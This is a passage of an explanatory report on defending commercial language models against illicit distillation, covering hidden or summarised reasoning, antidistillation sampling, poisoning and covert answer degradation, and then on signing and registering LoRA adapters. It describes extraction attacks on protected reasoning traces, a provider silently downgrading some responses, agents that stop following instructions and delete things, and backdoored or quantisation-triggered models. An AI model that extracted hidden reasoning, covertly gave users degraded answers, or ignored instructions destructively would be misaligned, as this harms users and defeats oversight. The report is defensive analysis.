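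A cut of that size would hurt a large campaign more than a small one. If it applied equally to all answers, the 16 million exchanges in the February report would shrink to between 160,000 and 1.6 million. Even 1.6 million is more than the 1.2 million examples in OpenThoughts 3, the open reasoning dataset. 160,000 would be too few for a broad copy but plenty for many narrow copies. The cut would not affect the insurance team, because it has one account, pays its bills and never asks for hidden reasoning.

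### What these controls cost other customers

Linking accounts requires the provider to collect and compare details about all its customers, including those who have done nothing wrong. These details can identify individuals. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched data attached to Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The same methods could identify a journalist or a lawyer who has good reason to keep an account private. Sharing account details with other companies and governments increases that risk, while sharing the wording of a copier's prompts reveals much less about individuals. A provider could limit the harm by deleting the data it uses to link accounts after a fixed period, and by sharing only what relates to confirmed campaigns.

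Customers who use an unapproved reseller, perhaps because it is cheap or because the provider doesn't serve their country, may later find that it has sold their conversations as training data.

The provider loses money too, because copiers are paying customers. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. At Opus 5.5's list prices, a trillion tokens would bring in between $4 million (all input) and $20 million (all output). A provider with weaker defences can take that income instead, so each company has a financial reason to leave the problem to others.

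Researchers are more likely than most customers to be mistaken for copiers. Someone who tests a model for bias or security flaws may send thousands of similar prompts on one narrow subject, often from a new account. Some distillation is also authorised. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that OpenAI and other developers offer distillation tools to business customers. A classifier based only on the pattern of requests can't distinguish customers who have permission from those who don't, so the provider also needs a record of who has it.

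The tighter identity checks add to this burden because they apply to the educational and security programmes through which many researchers get access. Developers have also had to change their software, because Anthropic no longer allows new accounts on several Claude models to edit the earlier part of a conversation that contains the model's reasoning. Anthropic says such edits have legitimate uses but are also a common technique for illicit distillation.

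Secrecy can make a restriction worse for the people it affects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 silently downgraded some requests, a safeguard the company described in a 319-page safety document. Fortune (2026) reports a wave of backlash when AI researchers learned of this in June 2026. A researcher who doesn't know that a weaker response was deliberate may publish it as a finding about the model. An open refusal gives a copier a little more information, but it also lets an honest user report a mistake.

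Bans do more damage than blocked requests because a user can lose saved prompts and unfinished work for clients. On 8 November, 机器之心 reported a surge of complaints about banned OpenAI accounts. Many came from people who had resold or shared access, but some users said they had done neither. OpenAI had not explained the bans, so the link to distillation was speculation. Many users also said they had not received the ban email, which contains the link normally used to appeal. In an earlier case, OpenAI restored a security researcher's account after 11 days and apologised.

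日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's account of its defences in November does not give a false-positive rate. Anthropic's figure of less than 0.1 per cent is for blocked requests, and the error rate for bans could be higher or lower. If a provider bans 10,000 accounts a week and 1 per cent of those bans are wrong, 100 legitimate customers lose their accounts every week. To judge whether the bans are fair, an official would need to know how many banned users appeal, how many get their accounts back, and how long that takes.

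## Changing what each answer reveals

A provider that can't stop a copier from collecting answers can still make each answer less useful for training. Most commercial services already hide the model's reasoning trace, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as a prime target for copiers. Researchers have also tested shorter answers, reworded answers, deliberate errors, and a way of choosing words that makes the answers worse for training another model. All of these can make the service worse for honest customers.

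### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Supervised fine-tuning corrects the student at every token of the teacher's text. If the teacher answers a mathematics problem with only "42", the student gets one or two corrections. If the teacher first writes 2,000 tokens of working, the student gets about 2,000 corrections from the same problem, and the largest are at the steps it predicted least well.

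Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and the student has a 90 per cent chance of getting each step right. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. A bare answer doesn't show which step went wrong. If training on the written steps raises the student's chance at each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the problem about 36 per cent of the time.

### How much a summary holds back

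In October 2026, Anthropic compared students trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 with students trained on summaries of it. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which a model must change a project's code so that its tests pass. Students trained on full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent, compared with 71.8 per cent for those trained on summaries. The gap of 43 problems is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of problems.

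The gap shows that summaries leave out something useful to a student. How well they work as a defence also depends on what the student would have scored without any of Claude's reasoning. Summaries removed more than 80 per cent of the benefit of copying if that score would have been 70 per cent, but less than 30 per cent of the benefit if it would have been 50 per cent.

A copier may also keep training the student after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of defences usually stop too early. They found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning produced better students than either method alone. Distillation widened the range of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts, which gave reinforcement learning more right answers to reward.

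A copier can partly reconstruct a model's reasoning from its answers and summaries. Student models trained on such reconstructions did worse at first than those trained on full traces, but Javaheri and colleagues found almost no difference on hard mathematics problems after reinforcement learning. The result held for an open teacher model and two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

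O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's experiment on coding and security, students trained on exact traces kept their lead even after a light round of reinforcement learning. The other study's result may be compatible with this, because its students had at most 3 billion weights, worked only on mathematics, and may have had more reinforcement learning. Summaries probably make copying more expensive, since the copier has to do more of the training itself, but a well-funded laboratory can afford that.

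### Withholding or summarising reasoning

OpenAI has hidden reasoning traces by default since before DeepSeek released R1. Google's Gemini showed its traces at first, and some prominent early reasoning research used them, but Google soon hid them too. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks fear of distillation was the likely reason.

Claude's reply to a developer contains a readable summary of the reasoning, the final answer, and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic calls a signature. The developer's software can't read this copy but sends it back unchanged with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Summarising the reasoning also reduces the risk of exposing a password or access key that the model has memorised.

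Even when the trace is hidden, the model can repeat its reasoning elsewhere in a response. OpenAI therefore scans the instructions that its models send to software tools, looking for reasoning before the customer receives them.

Customers lose something when a provider hides a model's reasoning, even if the final answer is just as good. *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026), by the developer-tools company Earendil, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens they can't read and can't move a conversation to another provider with its reasoning intact. O'Shei adds that a reasoning trace is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Operators who can't see the trace may not notice the problem until the agent has deleted something. A provider could reduce this risk by giving full traces to customers it has checked, though some of them might pass the traces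 on.

A provider can also withhold answers on one sensitive subject. Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards reportedly stopped a rival laboratory from using the model to improve its own model's hacking skills. Javaheri and colleagues consider this a sensible trade-off in a narrow, dangerous field. In most fields, withholding answers would harm legitimate users too much, because a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as someone who wants to train a model on it.

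### Tying reasoning to an account and a conversation

Even if a trace is encrypted, someone can take it to another conversation and try to get a model to reveal it there, so providers now check where a trace came from before they let a model use it. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's service drops the reasoning that followed it. On several Claude models, a trace can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account. Anthropic says this restriction also protects customers' privacy, because a leaked transcript could otherwise expose private information from the reasoning.

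According to Anthropic's developer page *Preserved thinking*, an account means the whole organisation for customers who use Anthropic's own service, but a single AWS account for those who use Amazon Bedrock. A company with several AWS accounts may therefore lose reasoning when it moves a conversation between them. Anthropic can also leave out reasoning that came from another account if that account is no longer in good standing. The model still answers without the earlier reasoning, so the quality of a long task may fall without an obvious error.

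Anthropic first applied the rules to new accounts, where it sees the most abuse linked to distillation. It applies them to everyone who uses Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 through its API. People who use Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a November 2026 post, treats protecting exact traces as a cybersecurity problem. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier messages succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI saw 16,000 attempts over two days in July. At the test rates, that many attempts would yield about 8,600 traces from the older model and 32 from the newer one. The tests cover only attacks that OpenAI thought to try, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

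### What the 90 to 99 per cent figure measures

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest "by around 90 to 99%". This refers to the tenfold to hundredfold fall in extracted reasoning tokens that Reuters reported. A copier who used to get 10 billion tokens would now get between 100 million and 1 billion, or 12,500 to 125,000 traces at 8,000 tokens each.

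Even the lower number might be useful. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) cites a project in which a model trained on only tens of thousands of traces outperformed o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The measure also leaves out summaries and final answers, so if copiers switch to those, the number of extracted reasoning tokens will fall by more than the benefit of copying does. A better measure would be the score, before and after reinforcement learning, of a student model trained on what copiers can still collect.

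### Antidistillation sampling

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed showing customers a full trace that is bad for training. Their method raises the probability of tokens that would make a student model worse if it trained on them.

The provider doesn't know which student a copier will use, so it tests the effect on a small stand-in called a proxy model. Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ) its loss on a set of problems, so that a higher ℓ means worse performance. For each token x that the teacher might write next, the effect of training the proxy on x is:

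Δ(x) = ℓ(θ + η∇log p(x; θ)) − ℓ(θ)

Here p(x; θ) is the probability that the proxy gives x after the text so far. The gradient ∇log p(x; θ) is the direction in which to change the weights to make x more likely, and η is the size of the change. If Δ(x) is positive, learning to write x makes the proxy worse at the problems. The teacher then picks x with probability:

q(x) = (1/Z) exp(log p_T(x)/τ + λΔ(x))

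p_T(x) is the teacher's usual probability for x, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random its choices are. λ sets how strongly the provider favours harmful tokens, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ at zero, the teacher writes as usual.

Suppose the teacher is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, τ and λ are both 1, and Δ is −0.5 for the first token and +0.5 for the second. The second token's probability rises to 0.64, so the teacher now usually picks it. A token that normally has a probability of 0.001 would remain very unlikely with the same Δ of +0.5, so the method keeps most of the text sensible.

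Calculating Δ directly would mean training and testing the proxy once for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a token. Savani and colleagues instead calculate g = ∇ℓ(θ) once. This is the direction that worsens the proxy fastest. They make a second copy of the proxy, move its weights a small distance ε in that direction, and compare the two copies:

Δ̂(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

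A token gets a bonus if the worsened copy assigns it a higher probability than the original does. For very small steps, Δ̂(x) equals Δ(x)/η, because both measure how far learning x would move the proxy in the harmful direction. The provider can account for the constant η when choosing λ. Each new token now requires only two extra calculations, one with each copy of the proxy.

Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion weights and a Qwen proxy with 3 billion, so the two extra calculations nearly doubled the arithmetic per token. The proportional increase would be much smaller for a large commercial model. The student was a Llama model with 3 billion weights, trained with a rank-128 adapter. In one comparison on mathematics, the teacher still answered 70 per cent of questions correctly while its traces left the student worse than before training. Simply making the teacher's choices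 more random had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 per cent. Savani's method worked even though the student and the proxy came from different model families.

The altered traces can be unpleasant to read and of little use to a customer who wants to check the working. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows cases in which the teacher's final answer was right but its working contained meaningless fragments or switched between languages.

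The protection may not last either. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. All three made the student worse after distillation. But after reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings performed almost as well as a student trained on normal traces, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, because it made the teacher so bad. The researchers think even a 10 per cent loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. Their student had only 0.5 billion weights, so the result may differ for larger models.

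Newer methods try to protect the answers better. One rewords a trace after the teacher has finished, so it can't affect the teacher's accuracy. Its developers report that it works on students with up to 32 billion weights. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of a trace, so that the rest stays coherent and the changes are harder to notice. Before relying on these methods, providers should also test them after reinforcement learning, especially those that keep all the information in the trace.

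### Nine defences compared

In *DistillGuard* (March 2026), Jiang tested three classes of simpler changes that a provider can make to a finished answer. Perturbation rewords the answer, poisoning replaces some answers with plausible wrong ones, and throttling removes information. Jiang tested three versions of each, but did not test antidistillation sampling or marks meant to survive in a student model.

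The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a rank-16 adapter trained on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts. The tests were MATH-500 for mathematics, HumanEval+ for short programs, and MT-Bench, in which a language model marks conversations out of 10. Jiang also measured how much each defence lowered the teacher's scores, to estimate how much worse the answers would be for customers.

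| Defence | Student, mathematics (%) | Student, programs (%) | Student, conversation | Teacher's relative loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Light rewording | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | about 0% |
| Medium rewording | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0% |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 8% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 4% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 13% |
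| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 24% |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 84% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 13% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 4% |

With 500 mathematics problems, a difference of less than about 6 points between two students could easily be chance. Only removing the working had an effect clearly larger than that. It left the student worse at mathematics than before training, so a copier who tested the result would keep the original model. Removing the working didn't reduce the student's programming score, which Jiang suggests is because a program already contains the logic of its solution. This result may not extend to larger software tasks, where Anthropic found that full reasoning helped.

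Removing the working also cut the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent. This is hard to explain, because Jiang describes the defence as deleting the working from a finished response and returning the final answer, which should leave a correct answer correct. The deletion may often have removed or damaged the answer as well. If so, the student trained on damaged answers, and missing reasoning can't account for all of its decline. A commercial service that lets the model finish reasoning in private should avoid most of this loss.

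Rewording had the worst trade-off. It gave no clear protection, yet it lowered the teacher's programming score by 9 to 12 per cent because it sometimes broke working code. Jiang's simple copier kept every answer without checking it, and a more careful one would probably do better. The teacher and student also came from the same model family, and a student from another family might do worse.

### Altering answers for suspected copiers

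A provider can spare most customers these drawbacks by altering answers only for accounts it suspects of distillation, as the joint advisory from the American security agencies recommends. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers".

*Hiding in Plain Sight* describes LADS, a system that tries to make answers less useful for training a copy without making any single answer worse. Normally, similar questions sent from a hundred accounts get a hundred different answers, and that variety is useful for training. LADS links the random choices behind these answers, so the copier gets less variety. A customer with one account would notice no difference, but LADS would also do little against the small insurance team, which has only one account.

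Deliberate errors are much harder to justify. In the earlier example of a classifier with a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate, about 1,000 of the 1,090 flagged requests were legitimate. If the provider blocks those requests, the customers know they have no answer and can ask elsewhere. But if it returns plausible wrong answers, an insurer might send a customer the wrong figure, or a programmer might install faulty code, with no reason to suspect the provider.

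One practical argument for keeping alterations secret is that a copier who sees a refusal can change accounts or prompts straight away, while one who unknowingly collects bad data may waste weeks of training. However, Jiang found no clear effect on the student's mathematics or programming even when 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Copiers can also test answers and discard the bad ones, whereas honest customers often ask a question because they can't check the answer themselves. The errors could also harm people who use the copied model but had no part in making it.

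Providers should therefore secretly change an answer only in ways that leave it correct and complete, such as by varying the wording less across linked accounts. If they have enough evidence to withhold or degrade an answer, they should refuse openly and offer an appeal. A provider that secretly alters answers should at least record which ones, so that it can warn any customer it later clears of suspicion.

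## Signing adapters and keeping a registry of them

A digital signature can show a hospital who vouches for an adapter it has found on a sharing site, and whether anyone has altered the file since it was signed. A registry can also record which base model the adapter belongs to and whether the hospital has approved it. Changing what a commercial model's answers reveal doesn't help the hospital check any of this.

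### From a hash to a signature

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. Changing a single weight in the adapter gives a completely different hash. If the hospital stores the hash on the day it tests the adapter, it can confirm a year later that it still has the same file.

However, *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a matching hash doesn't mean the file was the right one to begin with. Somebody may have swapped the adapter before the hospital first downloaded it. Printing the hash beside the download doesn't solve this, because an attacker who controls the site can replace both.

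A signature depends on a secret that the site doesn't hold. The maker signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. The whole process has six steps:

1. Hash the files. An adapter usually has a weights file and a configuration file, and each gets its own hash.
2. Write a manifest, a list of the file names and their hashes. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends one signed manifest for the whole set. If each file had its own signature, someone could pair new weights with an old configuration file and both signatures would still be valid.
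3. Sign the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the adapter itself doesn't change.
4. Publish the signature in a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but never deletes old ones. A maker who watches the log can spot signatures that someone else has made in the maker's name.
5. Verify at loading. The user's software checks that the signer is one the user trusts and that the signature is valid, then hashes the files again and compares them with the manifest. CoSAI advises doing this just before the model goes from disk into memory, which leaves little time for anyone to replace a file after the check.
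6. Revoke if necessary. A signature stays mathematically valid even if the maker later finds a serious fault. Somebody therefore has to record the withdrawal elsewhere, and the loading software has to consult that record.

If a private key leaks, a thief can sign anything with it. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The maker logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account, and receives a short-lived certificate. According to the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a user who checks the signature must specify the expected account and login provider. If someone steals the maker's login on 1 March, users can still trust signatures that entered Sigstore's log in February.

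Short-lived certificates depend on the service enforcing the time limit. The security company Chainguard found a flaw in Sigstore that turned one stolen login token into permanent signing access. Its *No, not RSA-2048* describes the flaw and explains how to fix it.

### The OpenSSF specification and its users

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for these signatures in June 2025. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), it works with any type of model file, and with Sigstore, company certificates and ordinary keys. At that point it covered file hashes and the signature, with details such as training data planned for later.

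NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue. CoSAI says this began in March 2025 and calls NGC the first major model-sharing site to offer signature checks at scale.

IBM also signs the LoRA adapters in its *Granite Core Library*. The library has three kinds of adapter, including one that estimates the certainty of the base model's answers. Each kind has a version for each of four base models, and all 12 versions have signatures covering their weights, configuration and a third file.

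IBM gives conflicting instructions for checking these signatures. The library's page says to verify through Sigstore, while IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* says to use a certificate for the same library. IBM may have changed the method without updating both pages. A user who follows the wrong instructions will probably see a genuine adapter fail the check, and may start ignoring failed checks. Signatures made for the certificate method may also be missing from the public log, since Sigstore's documentation mentions logging only for signatures made through Sigstore.

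IBM still calls model signing experimental, and the software's listing describes version 1.1.1 as "alpha". In 2026, a user can expect signatures from a few large publishers, but can't treat a missing signature as a sign of trouble.

### A manifest for one adapter

A list of hashes is enough to detect tampering, but the hospital needs more information to decide whether to use an adapter. The table gives a fuller manifest, with shortened hashes, for an imaginary adapter that summarises patient notes.

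| Field | Sample entry | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter hash | 4c1f…e92a | Ties the manifest to one exact file |
| Base-model hash | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 71ae…0c46 | Identifies the exact weights that the adapter corrects |
| Configuration | Rank 16, α = 32, all main matrices; b803…17d5 | Fixes how strongly and where the adapter acts |
| Data sources | 12,000 notes from one clinic, names removed, summaries by staff; d29b…5f60 | Lets a reviewer look for private data or a teacher's answers |
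| Maker | Example Clinic's notes team, 3 November 2026 | Shows who is responsible and whom to contact |
| Permitted use | Summaries that a clinician checks; no diagnosis | Gives the loading software a rule to apply |

The configuration needs a hash because editing it can change the adapter's behaviour without changing the weights file. The strength of the correction, γ, is α divided by the rank, so it is 2 here. Changing α from 32 to 64 would double every correction, but the hash of the weights file would still match.

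The base model's name is not precise enough to identify its weights, because a developer can publish new weights under an old name. The adapter adds its corrections to any weights whose matrices have the right shape. If the maker tested the adapter on one version and the hospital runs it on another, the maker's tests don't cover what the hospital is using.

A hash of the training data in the manifest lets the maker commit to a dataset while keeping it private. An auditor who later sees the dataset can confirm that it matches the hash. A match doesn't show that the maker trained on the data, or that staff wrote the summaries.

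CoSAI treats all such entries as claims by a named party. Users first decide whether they trust that party, and can stop trusting it if a claim turns out to be false. This works best for makers with a reputation to lose.

The extra fields can be in a different file from the signature. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean proposes keeping the record of how a model was built separate from the signature over its files. With separate statements, a testing laboratory can add its own results later, under its own name, without asking the maker to sign again.

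### Registry states and the loading gate

Nobody can edit a manifest after it is signed, so it can't record whether the hospital still approves an adapter. That information belongs in the registry, which gives each adapter one of four states.

| State | What has happened | Where the adapter may run |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired | The hospital has downloaded it and recorded its hash | Nowhere |
| Quarantined | A review is under way, or some evidence is missing | An isolated test machine without patient data |
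| Trusted | A named reviewer has approved it for one base model and use | Machines that do that job |
| Revoked | The hospital has withdrawn its approval | Nowhere |

A gate in the loading software enforces these states. It hashes the adapter's files and looks up the hashes in the registry. It loads the adapter only if the state is "trusted", the signature comes from an approved maker, the base model's hash matches, and the machine's job is among the permitted uses. The gate blocks any file not in the registry, so staff can't bypass a review by copying an adapter straight onto a server.

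These checks take little time. At an assumed 500 megabytes a second, hashing a 162-megabyte adapter takes about a third of a second, and the server has to do this at every swap. Hashing a 15-gigabyte base model takes 30 seconds, but the server needs to do that only at startup.

Revocation is slower if the gate keeps its own copy of the registry. If the copy updates once a day, a machine could still load an adapter up to 24 hours after it was revoked. An adapter already in memory will keep running until someone removes it, so the server should also recheck the state of loaded adapters. The registry should keep revoked entries and a record of every load so the hospital can find the summaries a faulty adapter produced.

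*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a similar gate that allows, quarantines or blocks each file. In its example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and uses a file format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so that the team can convert it to a safer format or ask for a signature. If the team loads the model on an isolated machine and it tries to open a network connection, the gate can block the model.

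Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos have not yet tested their design. They plan to measure how often it flags harmless files and how often staff need an exception. Both rates will matter a great deal while most public adapters are unsigned, and the gate will soon protect very little if reviewers grant exceptions every day.

A gate can also refuse a file that nobody has tampered with. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a group of servers that rejected a correctly signed model because of its licence.

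Other gates protect the provider instead of the user. AAIF's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains how a provider could let customers run confidential weights on their own machines but release the weights only to an approved program. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that OPAQUE's public demonstration of this system used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. If the system works on real hardware, it could stop a customer from taking an adapter file, but not from distilling the adapter's answers.

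### Company, public and government registries

The hospital's registry can be strict because the hospital controls its machines and needs only a few adapters. A public sharing site has to deal with makers it doesn't know. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how Google's Kaggle site tried making signatures automatic. When someone uploaded a model in the usual way, the site signed it with that person's account identity, entered the signature in a public log and displayed the model as signed. Only authorised accounts could sign in an organisation's name, which makes it harder to pass off a model as Meta's, for example.

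Automatic signing shows which account uploaded a file, but not who trained it. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes the same limit in signing by sites that distribute software. A site's signature protects users from an altered copy on a mirror (another site that carries the same files), but a release uploaded with a stolen login gets the same signature as a genuine one. Linux distributions such as Debian offer more assurance about a file's origin, because they accept source code from a vetted group and build the programs on their own machines. An adapter site would have to train each adapter itself from data it has inspected to do the same, and few sites could afford that for every upload.

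*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers that would show officials which advanced models exist and who is responsible for them. Developers would have to register a model before public release, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would include the model's size, the computing power used in training, the source of the training data and the results of safety tests. Developers wouldn't need a licence to release a registered model.

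To enforce this, McKernon and colleagues would require businesses that use advanced models to check that those models are registered. Developers who failed to comply could also be fined a percentage of their annual turnover. The check matters most when the developer is abroad and a fine would be hard to collect.

Such a register would miss nearly all adapters. McKernon and colleagues set the threshold above the models available in September 2024, and would let developers keep full records for only the most capable members of a model family. Training an adapter also takes too little computation to reach a threshold based on computing power. The register would be more relevant to a company that trained a large model on a rival's answers. The company would have to declare where its data came from, and an official could act on a false declaration without having to prove that the copying itself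 was unlawful.

### What a valid signature doesn't prove

Signing doesn't guarantee that a model is accurate, fair or robust, as CoSAI acknowledges. A maker can sign an adapter that contains a backdoor, perhaps without knowing it, and the signature will still be valid. Only tests of the adapter's behaviour can address that.

A signature is also no evidence that the maker had the right to use the training data. Someone who trained an adapter on Claude's answers, in breach of Anthropic's terms, could truthfully sign it as its maker. The registry would then hold an unauthorised copy of Claude's behaviour with a valid signature and a correctly identified maker.

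### Merged and compressed models

Many people run quantised versions of a model instead of the files that the original developer signed. In a quantised version, somebody has stored the weights in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of such files in one popular format on Hugging Face in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. Two contained no suitable files. For the other 198, Liu and Tsai asked whether an outsider could repeat the conversion from the published information and get exactly the same file.

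None of the 198 collections published enough information to recreate its files. Only 19 stated which version of the conversion software they had used, and none recorded the full software and processor settings. The missing details don't mean anyone had tampered with the files. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four of the collections, and only one matched when they used the published details alone. Once they supplied a missing compiler setting and the exact precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched on a standard PC processor.

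Signing both the original model and a compressed version doesn't show that the compressed version is a faithful copy. If a developer signs the original and a volunteer signs the compressed version, both signatures are valid even if the volunteer altered some weights during the conversion, because neither signature connects the two files. Statistical comparison may also miss the change. Liu and Tsai made small edits to one row of a model's word table so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical tests detected the edits.

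Merging an adapter into a base model W creates a new file, W + γBA. Even if the base model's developer and the adapter's maker each signed their own file, those signatures don't cover the merged one. CoSAI says that whoever changes a model should sign the result. That signature identifies who did the merging, but doesn't show that they added only this adapter.

A tool called *granite switch* combines a Granite base model with several of IBM's adapter libraries into a single new model, and adds control tokens and a conversation template. IBM's signatures on the separate adapters don't cover the combined model.

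To check a merged model, an outsider has to repeat the merge and compare hashes, so the manifest must record the hashes of the base model and adapter, the value of γ, the number format, the software version and, with several adapters, the order of the additions. The order matters because computers round. Suppose a weight is 0.50, two adapters each add 0.004, and the computer keeps two decimal places. Rounding after each addition gives 0.50, but adding the two corrections together first gives 0.51, so the merged models have different hashes even though nobody tampered with either.

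Merging is a simpler calculation than quantisation and should be easier to repeat exactly, though Liu and Tsai didn't test it. For quantised models, they propose that whoever converts a model should sign a list of all the inputs and settings. Independent groups would repeat the conversion and publish whether they got the same file, so ordinary users wouldn't have to. The groups would need to check the whole file, because checking a random tenth of it would give them only a one in ten chance of finding a change to a single block.

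Even an exact match shows only that the conversion was done as claimed. Researchers have built models that seem harmless at full precision but misbehave after quantisation, and repeating the conversion would produce the same harmful version.

The hospital can avoid part of this problem by keeping the adapter separate, because the gate can then check both signed files directly. If the hospital needs a merged model for speed, it should merge the trusted files itself and register the result as a new entry.

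### Checking an adapter without seeing it

A registry normally needs the adapter file to hash it, but a maker who sells adapters may not want to hand one over before payment. *ZKLoRA* (Roy, Potash and Villagra, 2025) offers a way to check part of an adapter's behaviour first, using zero-knowledge proofs. These let one party prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it.

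The buyer runs the base model and the seller keeps the adapter. At each adapted matrix, the buyer sends the incoming list x to the seller. The seller returns the correction BAx, which the buyer adds to the base model's result. For each matrix, the seller then produces a proof that the corrections came from the declared calculation. If any proof fails, the buyer rejects the adapter.

The buyer can check each proof in 1 to 2 seconds, so checking the proofs for all 80 adapted matrices in a test with a 70-billion-weight Llama model would take about 1 to 3 minutes. The seller took about 102 seconds on average to set up and produce each proof, which comes to more than two hours for all 80 if done one after another. The test input was only three sequences of five tokens.

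The proofs give the buyer evidence that the seller has an adapter that fits this base model and produced these corrections, which a signature can't do. They don't show whether the adapter works well, what data it learned from, or whether it has a backdoor. They also don't cover the whole model's calculation, because Roy and colleagues haven't yet added a cryptographic commitment for the lists that the buyer sends.

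The secrecy is also limited because the buyer sees both x and BAx, and BA is a fixed matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, a buyer who collected the corrections for 4,096 sufficiently different lists could in principle solve for BA and reconstruct the adapter. Each token supplies one list, so a few thousand tokens might be enough, and a seller should keep the trial short.

Newer systems try to prove how the adapter was made. *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to fine-tuning, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) aims to prove that a model came from a public starting point, a declared training program and a particular dataset. Such proofs would make the manifest's data field much harder to fake, but they wouldn't reveal where the text in the dataset came from. A copier could still describe a teacher model's answers as the work of its own staff.

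### Copiers who never register

Registries protect people who check them but do almost nothing to stop someone from making a copy. The insurance team keeps its adapter private, so the adapter never goes through a check that someone else controls. An industrial copier can release a complete model under its own name and sign it as any other developer would.

Mirrors also weaken control over shared adapters. A mirror can carry unsigned files or remove an adapter's signature, which is a separate file, and users who don't check signatures won't notice. A user who verifies signatures can safely download an approved adapter from any mirror, because an altered file will fail the check.

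Revocation has a similar weakness on public sites. If a site blocks a revoked adapter by its hash but accepts unknown files by default, it would let in a trivially altered version, which has a new hash. The hospital's gate would refuse this version because nobody has approved it.

Supporters of registries can reply that most people depend on a few sharing sites and hosting companies, which can demand signatures. Kaggle's trial suggests this needn't make uploading harder, and CoSAI says sharing sites could reject files with invalid or incomplete signatures. A company that runs adapters for its customers has even more control because it can refuse to load unsigned ones. If someone later proves that an adapter is an unauthorised copy, the site or host could find everything else from the same signer and suspend the account.

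This is a good answer to careless or anonymous distribution because it would make popular copies harder to find and leave evidence of who released them. However, a copier can open accounts under false names, as the distillation campaigns did with thousands of accounts, and the site can't tell from a signature whether an adapter imitates another company's model. People with their own hardware can also keep using files from sites that have no such rule.

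A strict rule would also burden hobbyists and researchers, who make many of the adapters on public sites. Some have good reasons to hide their names. A site could let them sign under a pseudonym, which would let users tell whether two adapters came from the same maker, but the owner of a teacher model would not know whom to pursue. Hosting companies have more reason to require a verified identity, because they run the adapter themselves and their customers may never see the file.

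## Reviewing an adapter's source before using it

A signature shows who vouches for an adapter, but the hospital still has to decide whether to trust that person's work. It starts its source review with the checks that take the least effort, so that it can reject an obviously unsuitable adapter before starting the more demanding ones.

### A useful adapter that leaks data

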